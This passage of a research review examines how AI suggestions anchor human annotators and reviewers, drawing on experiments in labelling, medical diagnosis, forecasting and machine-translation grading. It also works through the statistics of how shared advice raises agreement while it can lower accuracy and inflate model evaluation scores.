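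Five annotators worked on each of the 200 excerpts in every version of the task. One group worked alone. A second saw a list of "suggested tags" from GPT-4 below the excerpt. A third saw the same list with a note that the tags came from AI. A fourth saw GPT-4's choices already highlighted in the interface, a form of pre-annotation. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston. The published abstract by Schroeder and colleagues gives 350 annotators, which fits seven runs of 50 people each, but the full text of another version gives 410.

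Annotators readily accepted the suggestions. A label counted as the group's choice if at least three of the five annotators applied it. Groups that couldn't see GPT-4's suggestions chose 40% of the labels it had suggested. When annotators could see the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% without suggestions to 38% when the interface had highlighted them in advance.

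This changed what the data appeared to show about the people in the conversations. Annotators working alone found four instances of "Basing decisions on data", making it the rarest of the personal motivations for getting vaccinated. Annotators who could see GPT-4's list found 19. A health department that used the assisted labels could have concluded that statistics mattered a good deal to this community.

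Annotators took longer with the suggestions, averaging between 66 and 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds without them. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators also felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better. But they failed simple test questions about as often as before, so their understanding may not have improved.

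Tversky and Kahneman offer a possible reason for the extra confidence. They observed that people feel surer of a prediction when the information behind it is consistent, even if the pieces overlap and so add little. An annotator who sees a suggested label and then finds it plausible may feel that two judges have reached the same conclusion, even though her judgment is no longer independent of the suggestion.

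The most worrying result for AI developers concerns the measurement of models. Schroeder and colleagues used the groups' labels as the reference and calculated F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and reward a model for finding the right labels without adding wrong ones:

| Model | Score against unassisted labels | Score against labels made with that model's help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
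| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Both models scored higher because people had moved the reference labels closer to the models' own, which had not changed. On one label, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. A developer who let a model draft the reference labels, had people approve them, and then tested the same model against the result could mistake a mediocre model for a good one.

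However, GPT-4's suggestions may have been right. The task has no expert reference label, and five hurried crowd workers are not an ideal standard. Perhaps "Basing decisions on data" did apply to 19 excerpts and the unassisted annotators overlooked most of them. The experiment can't rule this out, so it does not prove that the suggestions made people less accurate. A further test would score each model against labels that people made with the other model's help. A large drop in a model's score would suggest that annotators had adopted the labeling tendencies of the particular model that advised them.

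Even so, before treating assisted labels as a reference, the developer should have some independent reason to think the model's judgments are better than those of unassisted people. The assisted labels can't supply that reason, because they are already influenced by the model's judgments.

### Whether it is rational to follow the adviser

Defenders also reply more generally that following a usually correct adviser is often sensible, even if it means sharing the adviser's occasional mistakes. Even the flight simulator results support them. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. The aided students averaged 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked properly and 6.2 fewer on the 12 where it failed.

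These figures also show roughly how often the aid would have to fail before it did more harm than good. Each event where the aid worked gained about 0.13 of a correct response, and each event where it failed lost about 0.52. If the students had kept relying on it to the same extent, the gains and losses would have cancelled out when it failed on about one event in five. It failed on about one in eight. Goddard cites research suggesting that advice remains useful until its reliability drops to about 70%, or about three failures in ten.

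Medical studies show the same mix of gains and losses. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested 120 medical students and found that correct advice reduced errors of omission by 38% to 47%, while incorrect advice increased them by 25% to 33%. Students are better off with the advice if it is correct much more often than not.

To illustrate the defenders' point, suppose a reviewer correctly labels 80% of chatbot answers as "accurate" or "inaccurate", the adviser gets 88% right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 27.2% of answers. The adviser will be right on 17.6% of all answers and the reviewer on 9.6%, so the adviser will be right in about 65% of disagreements. If the reviewer knows nothing else about an answer, she should always accept the adviser's label, which will raise her accuracy from 80% to 88%. Her relative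 self-reliance will then be zero, which would look like severe automation bias even though she has made the best use of what she knows.

But a reviewer usually knows something else or can find it out. She may be sure about one answer and guessing about another, and she can look up a drug interaction. The students in the simulator failed to use information that was already on the screen. They could have done better than either the aid or their unaided classmates by letting the aid alert them to events and then checking the gauges before they acted.

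A reviewer who always follows the advice is exactly as accurate as the adviser, so the developer could have used the adviser's labels directly and saved the cost of the reviewer. The developer pays for a person mainly to catch the 12% of answers that the adviser gets wrong, and this reviewer catches none of them.

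## The case that the effect depends on when and how advice is shown

In the apartment experiment, where advice looked helpful, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model's. In the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, where advice looked dangerous, GPT-4's suggestions were on the screen from the start. Some researchers suspect that this difference in timing partly explains the different results. In their view, the effect of advice depends on how much thinking people do before they see it and on which items they see it for.

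### Judging first or starting from a suggestion

Suppose a reviewer reads the painkiller answer, enters a score of 9, and only then sees the adviser's 4. She has already looked for mistakes herself, and she can see from the gap between the scores that she may have missed one. If the 4 is there when she opens the answer, she can start by asking whether 4 seems reasonable, which is an easier question. She might say yes to a 3 or a 6 as well.

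Pre-annotation tools work the second way by design, so that reviewers don't have to start with a blank form. Many reviewers work under these conditions, but the apartment experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues didn't test them, so its favourable result doesn't support the use of pre-filled labels.

When reviewers judge each item before seeing the advice, the developer also gets an unassisted label for every item and can count how often the advice changed a right answer to a wrong one. With pre-filled labels, the developer doesn't know what the reviewer would have answered without the advice.

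But whether reviewers answer before or after seeing the advice can't explain the whole dispute. The clinicians in Goddard's review who switched from right answers to wrong ones had all given their own answers first.

### Making people think before they see advice

A *cognitive forcing function* is a design feature that makes people think at the moment of decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these functions in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed data from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested answers and identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

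Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, they had to choose an answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The table shows how people did at picking out the ingredient:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right on meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
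| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, immediate advice lowered people's accuracy by 41 percentage points, and the forcing designs recovered 19 of those points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, however. The figures imply that people with the forcing designs did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so deciding before seeing the advice may be no better than waiting half a minute for it.

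People rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the systems they liked and trusted least. Forcing most clearly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, who followed wrong suggestions 57% of the time with it and 77% without it. Among everyone else, the rates were 37% and 50%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The people who enjoy hard thinking also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than immediate advice.

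Cognitive forcing can also come after a person has seen the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people judged whether AI-written plans and drafts were ready to use. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their final opinion, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both.

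Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Combining it with the what-if questions brought no extra benefit, although people found those questions more helpful. A developer who chose between the two exercises by asking reviewers which they preferred would probably have picked the less effective one.

In *Engaging with AI* (2025), asking people to think about their own confidence barely improved their ability to tell good advice from bad. People who answered reflective questions about the AI's suggestions still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Questions may help more if they send people back to the work they are judging, as the questions about assumptions did.

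### Tests of the order with professionals

Most of the people in these experiments were not experts in the task. But *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven of them saw the AI's opinion along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing it.

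The AI gave a confidence figure for each finding and put a red flag beside those at 60% or above. Its confidence barely differs between a finding at 59% and one at 61%, so the researchers could measure the flag's effect by comparing findings on either side of the threshold. Radiologists who saw the AI's opinion from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who made a diagnosis before seeing it reported 25% and 40%. They almost never changed a diagnosis after seeing the flags, so their smaller jump must mostly reflect real differences between the findings. The flag appears to have caused the rest of the jump in the first group.

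Showing the AI's opinion first also made the radiologists agree more with one another (a kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.49). Accuracy was about the same in either order, at 91% with the AI first and 90% with the radiologist first. The AI alone was 94% accurate.

The two accuracy figures are so close because advice-first helped on some findings and hurt on others. For findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree, and so trusted the reference labels most, accuracy was:

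| | AI's opinion first | Radiologist's judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

With only 19 radiologists, these differences could easily be chance. If they are real, showing the AI's opinion first gains 2 points when the AI is right and loses 4 when it is wrong, so it would help overall if the AI were right more than two-thirds of the time. Judging first seems to make people less influenced by good advice as well as bad, so it helps only if enough of the advice is bad.

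A newer trial with a language model fits this pattern. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4, whose opinion they saw either before or after giving their own. The AI alone averaged 87%, while physicians with conventional resources scored 75%. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second. This 3-point difference was not statistically significant, though the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the AI's opinion first.

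So the research doesn't support a rule that people should always judge first. When the adviser is clearly better than the people it advises, making them answer first can lead them to disregard good advice.

### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

A developer could also have everyone judge first but show advice on only some items. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tried this with 1,096 people. Participants estimated the risk that each of 50 criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. The advice was an algorithm's estimate of the same risk. A second program, trained on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment, used the defendant's details and both estimates to predict whether showing the advice would help.

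They compared it with four alternatives. The score in the table is 1 minus the average distance between the estimate and what happened, so higher is better:

| When people saw the advice | Score | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | – |
| At random times | 0.578 | 0.77 |
| Always | 0.578 | 0.32 |
| When the program predicted it would help | 0.622 | 0.81 |
| Only when it was in fact better than the person's estimate | 0.653 | 0.79 |

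People did better when the program chose when to show advice than when they always saw it, although it showed them advice on only 37% of the defendants. They also slightly outscored the algorithm, at about 0.60. Under a scoring rule that penalises large errors more heavily, their advantage over constant advice was smaller, and they scored slightly below the algorithm.

People also gave advice far more weight when they saw it less often. This happened even when the advice appeared at random, so good timing can't be the whole reason. Noti and Chen suggest that people get used to constant advice and start to ignore it, but they say their experiment can't confirm this.

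Constant advice also changed the estimates people made before they saw the advice for a case. People working alone put a defendant's risk at zero in 10.5% of cases, and these estimates were more accurate than their average. The algorithm never predicted zero, and people who always saw its advice almost never did either, even in their first estimates. People given selective advice still chose zero 11.0% of the time. This is another reason to doubt that a reviewer's first judgment stays independent once they have seen a lot of advice.

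Compared with constant advice, selective advice reduced the share of harmless defendants whom people rated as high-risk from 38% to 23%, but raised the share of actual violators whom they rated as low-risk from 42% to 51%. If the same happened in grading, reviewers would wrongly reject fewer good answers but accept more bad ones. The program also has to learn from cases with known outcomes, which a developer may not have.

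Developers more often choose which items people see. According to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), the usual way to combine people and language models in labelling is to have the model label everything and send people the items on which it is least confident. This saves money, but people then see the model's opinion mainly where it is least reliable. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the model was right on only 46 of 122 low-confidence items. A reviewer who had learned to trust the model on ordinary items would be badly misled if she trusted it as much on these.

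In the same experiment, showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items the model got right and by a non-significant 5.3 points on items it got wrong. The researchers treat this gap as a sign of over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition, because even on items the model got wrong, people did no worse than they had without help. Perhaps seeing two answers forced them to choose for themselves. For a similar reason, *Double Triangle Annotation* has people judge between two conflicting outputs rather than accept or reject a single suggestion.

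### Telling people about anchoring

A warning would be easier to add than any of these designs. *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested one with six analysts who labelled the topics in American schools' improvement plans. The analysts worked on some plans alone, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and an instruction to be sceptical of them because of anchoring.

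| | Alone | With suggestions | With suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words read per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The warning removed about 2 of the 19 percentage points that the suggestions had added to agreement with the model. Analysts also worked faster with the warning, though checking more carefully would normally take longer. Practice may explain their speed, because each analyst did the plans with the warning last.

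In an earlier stage, pairs of analysts drew up their own lists of topics. The pair working alone listed 15 topics, 4 of which matched the model's. The pair who received the warning listed 11, 7 of which matched. Two people are too few to show that the warning backfired, but it didn't stop the model's list from influencing them.

Akter and colleagues treat the unassisted labels as correct, so they can't show that the analysts were wrong to move toward the model. Their result is also less encouraging than Skitka's, whose training did make students follow fewer wrong instructions. A training session may do more than a line of instructions. People may also find it easier to learn to distrust a machine's orders than to ignore a suggestion they have already read.

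### What a first judgment costs

Judging before seeing the AI's advice added little time in the two medical experiments. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in both orders. Everett's physicians took 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when they saw the AI's advice first, a difference that became statistically significant only after the researchers removed six people who hadn't followed the instructions. Pre-filled suggestions don't always save time. They slowed Schroeder's annotators and, without a warning, barely changed the speed of Akter's analysts.

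The timing of advice matters more when people have little time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people wrote an essay defending a decision, based on a set of conflicting documents. With 10 minutes, people who had a chatbot only for the first third of the time scored 3.80 on average, and those who had it only for the last third scored 1.86. With 30 minutes, the early group scored 4.51 and the late group 5.77, though this difference was not significant by itself. Grading an answer is a smaller task than writing an essay, but a reviewer with a strict quota may be closer to the 10-minute group. Requiring her to judge before seeing the advice could leave her with a hasty judgment and no time to use it.

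Another objection is that a first judgment can itself become an anchor. The radiologists who judged first changed 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. They found the AI useful for 17% of the X-rays, while those who saw its opinion from the start found it useful for 36%. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% when they were most confident. The link between confidence and switching remained after the researchers accounted for whether each answer was right, so confident people were not keeping their answers only because those answers were better.

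How firmly people hold to a first answer seems to vary a good deal. In the apartment experiment, people who had already committed to a price still changed most of their estimates. They were lay people adjusting a number, whereas the radiologists were professionals who would have had to reverse a yes or a no. Zhi and colleagues also found that late help can make people hold a view less firmly. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot near the end wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, and made about as many arguments.

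A developer can limit the downside of model advice by asking for a second look only where it might matter. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) at the language-learning company Duolingo had annotators label sentences before anyone considered the model's output. A senior expert then reviewed random samples, along with selected cases where the model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The team chose this order partly because of Schroeder's findings, but didn't test it against the alternative.

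Like the reviewer, the adviser may need protection from being influenced by the other's answer. When Everett's physicians went first, they pasted their answers into the chat before the AI gave its own. In a sample of these cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A physician who took that overlap as confirmation was partly relying on her own opinion. A developer can prevent this by generating the advice before the adviser sees the reviewer's answer.

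## Why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

When several reviewers see the same advice, their scores move toward the adviser's and so closer together, whether or not the adviser's score is right. This process can explain both the greater consistency in the apartment experiment and the labels adopted from the advice in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. Simple algebra shows when it helps and when it does harm.

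### A model of advice

Say reviewers score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Before any advice, a reviewer's error on an answer has two parts: a bias, *b*, which all the reviewers share, and some scatter, *e*, which differs from one reviewer to the next and averages zero. The scatter has a standard deviation of *s*. The adviser's own score is off by *d*. A reviewer who gives the advice a weight of *w* ends up with this error:

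final error = (1 − w)(b + e) + wd

Reviewers all receive the same advice, so their final scores differ only because of the scatter in their initial scores. If the initial scores have spread s and each reviewer moves a fraction w of the way toward the advice, the final scores have spread (1 − w)s. Moving halfway therefore halves the spread, even if the adviser is wildly wrong.

The adviser's error affects accuracy instead, through the term wd, which is the same for every reviewer. For the average of *n* reviewers:

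mean squared error = [(1 − w)b + wd]² + (1 − w)²s²/n

Adding reviewers shrinks the second term, because their scatter partly cancels out. It does nothing to the first.

The table shows results for reviewers who have no bias of their own, a scatter of 10 points, and a weight of 0.5 on advice. "Typical error" is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Advice | Spread between reviewers | Typical error of one reviewer | Typical error of a ten-person average |
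|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Exactly right | 5 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 8 points too high | 5 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| 20 points too high | 5 | 11.2 | 10.1 |

Advice that is 8 points too high makes each reviewer more accurate but makes the average of ten reviewers less accurate. The reviewers' own errors mostly cancel out in the average, but the 4 points of error that each one takes on from the advice do not. When the advice is 20 points too high, even individual reviewers are less accurate than they would be alone, but they agree as closely as they would if the advice were perfect.

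With these numbers, advice helps a single reviewer if it is off by less than about 17 points, but it helps the average of ten reviewers only if it is off by less than about 5.5.

Each reviewer can use advice sensibly and still make the group's average less accurate. If the adviser is typically off by 8 points, the best weight for a reviewer working alone to give its score is 0.61, so one who moves halfway towards it is slightly too cautious. But when ten reviewers' scores are averaged, the best weight for the adviser's score is only about 0.14. A developer could collect ten scores without advice and then mix in the adviser's score at that weight. This would give a typical error of 2.9, compared with 4.3 for the average of ten reviewers with advice and 3.2 without it.

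Researchers who study the "wisdom of crowds" know this trade-off well. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (Atwell and Twyman, 2023) describes it as "a race between individual accuracy and predictive diversity". The paper uses the theorem that a group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the diversity of their estimates. This rearranges the equation for bias and noise, with diversity as the squared noise. When ten reviewers see advice that is 8 points too high, their average squared error falls by 59 but their diversity falls by 67.5, so the group's squared error rises by 8.5.

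Advice helps a group more when its members share a bias. In the painkiller example, the reviewers were 2 points too generous and the adviser was right, so even a very large group would have benefited. But if the adviser has the same bias as the reviewers, advice reduces the scatter in their scores without reducing the bias, which makes the reviewers look more reliable.

Language models learn from human writing, so they may well share human biases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors of three language models with those of people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. People's forecasts from before ChatGPT's release tended to be too high or too low on the same subjects as the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.87). This is weak evidence because the comparison covered only five subject categories.

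### The effective number of reviewers

A real adviser usually scores some answers too high and others too low. Suppose its errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 8. It has no overall bias, but the reviewers still share half of its error on each answer. The shared part of their errors has a variance of 4², or 16, and the individual part 5², or 25, so the correlation between two reviewers' errors is 16/41, or 0.39.

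A formula from survey statistics converts this correlation, *r*, into the number of independent reviewers who would carry the same information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0.39, ten reviewers are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The effective number can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6, however many reviewers the developer hires.

Each advised reviewer is still more accurate than an unadvised one, so whether the developer gains depends on how many people grade each answer:

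| Reviewers per answer | Typical error without advice | Typical error with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

A developer who pays for one or three reviewers per answer should show them this advice, but one who pays for ten should not, because even seven reviewers without the advice would be more accurate, on average, than any number with it.

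*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine language models were. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time.

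Shared errors can also make a difference between two AI systems look more certain than it is. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, made ten AI judges by prompting each of five language models in two ways, and had the judges compare pairs of answers. A statistical test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples from one category of questions, while a test that counted each pair of answers once found one in 52%. A developer whose reviewers share an adviser should likewise count each answer once, rather than treat each reviewer's vote as independent.

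If the adviser favours one of the systems, its advice will distort the comparison between them. Suppose it overrates model A's answers by 8 points and scores model B's correctly. Reviewers who move halfway towards the adviser's scores will give A a false lead of 4 points. Grading more answers won't remove that lead, and will make the developer more confident in it.

### Using more than one adviser

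If a shared adviser is the problem, the developer could give different reviewers different advisers. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* offers some support from two experiments, in which 947 people predicted an inflation figure and 1,198 estimated the number of candies in a bowl. Groups were more accurate when people chose their own source of help than when the researchers assigned the same sources at random. The advantage came from more varied mistakes, not from most people choosing the best source. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) similarly concludes that the best judge to add to a crowd is the one who differs most from the others.

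However, language models from different companies may not differ enough to make independent errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91% to 93% of one set of answers. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.21 among the ten weaker judges. Spiro's three models had a correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. Similarly, in the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama's labels scored 0.44 against those of unassisted people but 0.62 against GPT-4's.

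In the example with ten reviewers, suppose five use one adviser and five use another that is equally accurate. The effective number of reviewers rises from 2.2 to only 2.7 if the advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.56, compared with 3.9 if their errors are uncorrelated. A less capable model could be a more independent adviser, though its advice would be wrong more often. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller ones.

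It is less clear how far the models' shared mistakes have spread to people who only have access to the models. Spiro studied 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. People's forecasts moved toward what the language models would have predicted, but Spiro found no significant effect after accounting for movement toward the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. These forecasters were also more accurate than the models and were not shown a model's answer.

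### When reviewers use advice unequally

So far, every reviewer has given the advice the same weight. If some rely on it more than others, the difference becomes a new source of disagreement:

spread² = (average of (1 − w)²) × s² + (variance of w) × (d − b)²

If half of the reviewers copy the adviser's score and half ignore it, the average weight on the advice is still 0.5. But if the advice is 20 points too high, the spread of scores rises from 10 to 12.2, because half of the scores equal the adviser's and the rest are scattered around the correct one. If every reviewer gave the advice a weight of 0.5, the spread would fall to 5.

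People do seem to differ in how much they rely on AI advice. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked carbon dioxide figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Their attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors did, and those who were sceptical of AI caught more of the errors. Unequal use of the advice may also be one reason it didn't reliably bring people's predictions closer together in the reoffending pilot.

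Reviewers who choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate" can't move halfway, but their agreement can still rise while their accuracy falls. Take two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other and of the adviser. They agree on 68% of answers. Now give them an adviser that is right only 70% of the time:

| How often each reviewer copies the adviser | Accuracy | Agreement |
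|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 68% |
| On half of the answers | 75% | 73% |
| On nine answers in ten | 71% | 93% |

When the reviewers copy the adviser half of the time, they agree on 82% of the answers it gets right and 52% of those it gets wrong, so their disagreements would help a developer find its mistakes. When they copy it 90% of the time, they agree on 85% of the answers it gets wrong, so their disagreements would point to far fewer of its mistakes.

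### The housing comments

*ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement and the labels themselves changed together. Annotators read social media comments about the housing market and labelled how concerned each writer was, which factors affected affordability, and what the writer thought was making things better or worse. They labelled one set of comments by themselves, then corrected a language model's labels on another set.

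The annotators agreed much more in the second round. They also changed how often they used some labels and how they combined them. Francis and colleagues conclude that the model's help eroded the annotators' subjectivity.

Schroeder and colleagues compared separate groups of people, but here the same annotators did both rounds, so differences between groups can't explain the change. Different comments in the second set are also an unlikely explanation, because the model's own labels should then have shifted in a similar way, and they didn't. Practice is harder to rule out, because the assisted round came second and the annotators may by then have learned to interpret the labels more alike. The shift also doesn't show whether the labels became more or less accurate.

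### What to measure besides agreement

Beck and colleagues point out that studies reporting good results from pre-annotation have often measured quality by agreement, which can be misleading when everyone saw the same suggestions. They also cite a finding that people's errors are more systematic and less random with pre-annotation. To find out whether advice helps, a developer also needs to measure accuracy against reference labels from people who haven't seen the advice.

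Overall accuracy can rise even while reviewers stop catching the adviser's mistakes. The developer should therefore also measure over-reliance, by comparing the accuracy of advised and unassisted reviewers on the items where the adviser is wrong. If there are too few such items, the developer can plant some, which researchers call *seeded errors*.

Reference labels are expensive, but a developer can learn something without them by comparing advised reviewers with people who saw no advice. In the example with a scatter of 10 points, the typical gap between two reviewers' scores would be:

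| Advice | Both advised | One advised, one not | Neither advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points too high | 7.1 | 11.9 | 14.1 |
| 20 points too high | 7.1 | 15.0 | 14.1 |

The gap between two advised reviewers is the same in both rows, but the gap between an advised and an unadvised reviewer differs. When the advice is 20 points too high, that gap is larger than the one between two unadvised reviewers.

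This comparison works because the unadvised reviewers in the example have no shared bias. If they did, advice that corrected the bias could also make advised reviewers' judgments differ from theirs, and the developer would need at least a small sample of reference labels to tell whether the advice improved or reduced accuracy.

The developer can also compare groups of reviewers who saw different advisers, much as researchers in machine translation have measured agreement between separate groups of translators. Agreement between the groups is stronger evidence than agreement within one group, but it will still be too high if the advisers make the same mistakes.

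### When disagreement is information

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues say that when a subjective task has no correct label to compare answers against, nobody can meaningfully judge whether advice improves accuracy. Advice could still make people more consistent, but the developer would have to decide whether that is desirable.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual practice of treating disagreement between annotators as technical noise. Suppose a developer asks people to rate a consoling message from a chatbot. Younger reviewers give it an average of 3 out of 10 because it sounds formal, and older reviewers give it an average of 7 for the same reason. The model adviser gives it a 5, and every reviewer moves 40% of the way towards that score. The groups' averages become 3.8 and 6.2, so the overall average is still 5, but the gap between the groups shrinks from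 4 points to 2.4. The developer would then underestimate the difference between the groups, which may be the most useful thing to know about the message.

If everyone gave advice the same known weight, the developer could reverse the calculation and recover the original gap. In practice, the weight differs between people, and perhaps between the two groups.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) aims to estimate several groups' views instead of a single correct label. It notes that language models capture some perspectives better than others, and examines where a limited budget for human annotation would help most. A model that advises reviewers could therefore pull those from poorly represented groups further from their own views than it pulls other reviewers.

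Schroeder and colleagues raise a related problem, that a model may apply a label differently from the people using it. GPT-4 scored 0.20 against unassisted annotators on "Health Education & Support", but 0.76 against annotators who had seen its suggestions. Those who saw the suggestions may have adopted the model's definition of health education. If so, the study would be using the same label to measure something slightly different.

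Assistance can widen the range of labels people use rather than narrow it. Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025) studied a task in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* in which people label words by the kind of situation they evoke, such as a purchase or a journey. Annotators used a wider variety of labels with a language model's help than without it. Suggestions can remind people of options they would have overlooked, so the variety of labels may grow even if annotators agree more about each item.

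Many tasks also mix questions of fact with questions of interpretation. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo) proposes measuring disagreement on the two separately when people label video. One measure covers when an event starts and ends, and the other covers whether it is "normal" or "abnormal". A developer could apply the same idea to the painkiller answer by asking reviewers to rate its tone before they see any advice, then showing them the adviser's opinion on the dosage.

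## Grading machine translations with errors already marked

Studies of machine translation are the closest test of whether the apartment result also holds for grading AI outputs. Professional translators grade AI translations in which a model has marked possible errors, and researchers measure how much the translators agree. Experts had also marked errors in some of the same translations without help, so researchers could compare the assisted grades with expert ones. The studies of vaccine conversations and housing comments had no expert grades for comparison.

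### How the grading works

Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ranks translation systems with the help of human reviewers. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a grading method that doesn't require specially trained experts. The reviewer highlights every error in a segment, usually a sentence or short paragraph, and labels it "major" if it changes the meaning or "minor" if it concerns grammar or style. She then scores the segment from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect). In one example, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" using a German verb for putting something in. The reviewer marked the verb and gave the translation 70.

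The error marks stay on the screen while the reviewer chooses a score. Kocmi and colleagues intended this to encourage her to take every error into account. It also means that anyone who changes the marks can influence the score.

The expert method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), is slower. Experts also sort each error into a category, and a formula calculates the score, usually by deducting 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one.

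In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2025) tested a version of error span annotation with AI help on English–German translations from 12 AI systems and one human translator. A program based on GPT-4 first marked suspected errors, a form of pre-annotation. Then 21 professional translators, all native German speakers, removed, changed or added marks and chose a score, with no suggested score from GPT-4.

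### More marks and lower scores

With GPT-4's help, reviewers marked more than three times as many errors and gave lower scores:

| | Errors marked per segment | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers without help | 0.45 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4 alone | 1.51 | – |
| Reviewers with GPT-4's marks | 1.63 | 76.7 |

This could mean that reviewers accepted false marks and penalised good translations for them, or that they found real errors that the unassisted reviewers missed. Kocmi and colleagues report that WMT's experts marked 3.37 errors per segment in the same translations, so the unassisted reviewers probably missed many errors.

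Careful reviewers can also mark more errors and give lower scores without any AI help. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) compared three groups grading the same English–Russian translations. WMT's reviewers, who typically spent 34 seconds on a segment, marked 0.65 errors per segment. Better-qualified reviewers using the same method marked 3.34, and professional linguists with no time pressure marked 4.66. Across eight sets of translations, WMT's reviewers gave an average score of about 87 and the better-qualified reviewers about 71. WMT's reviewers caught 21% of the errors the linguists marked, while a GPT-4o version of the program that Zouhar and colleagues used caught 44%.

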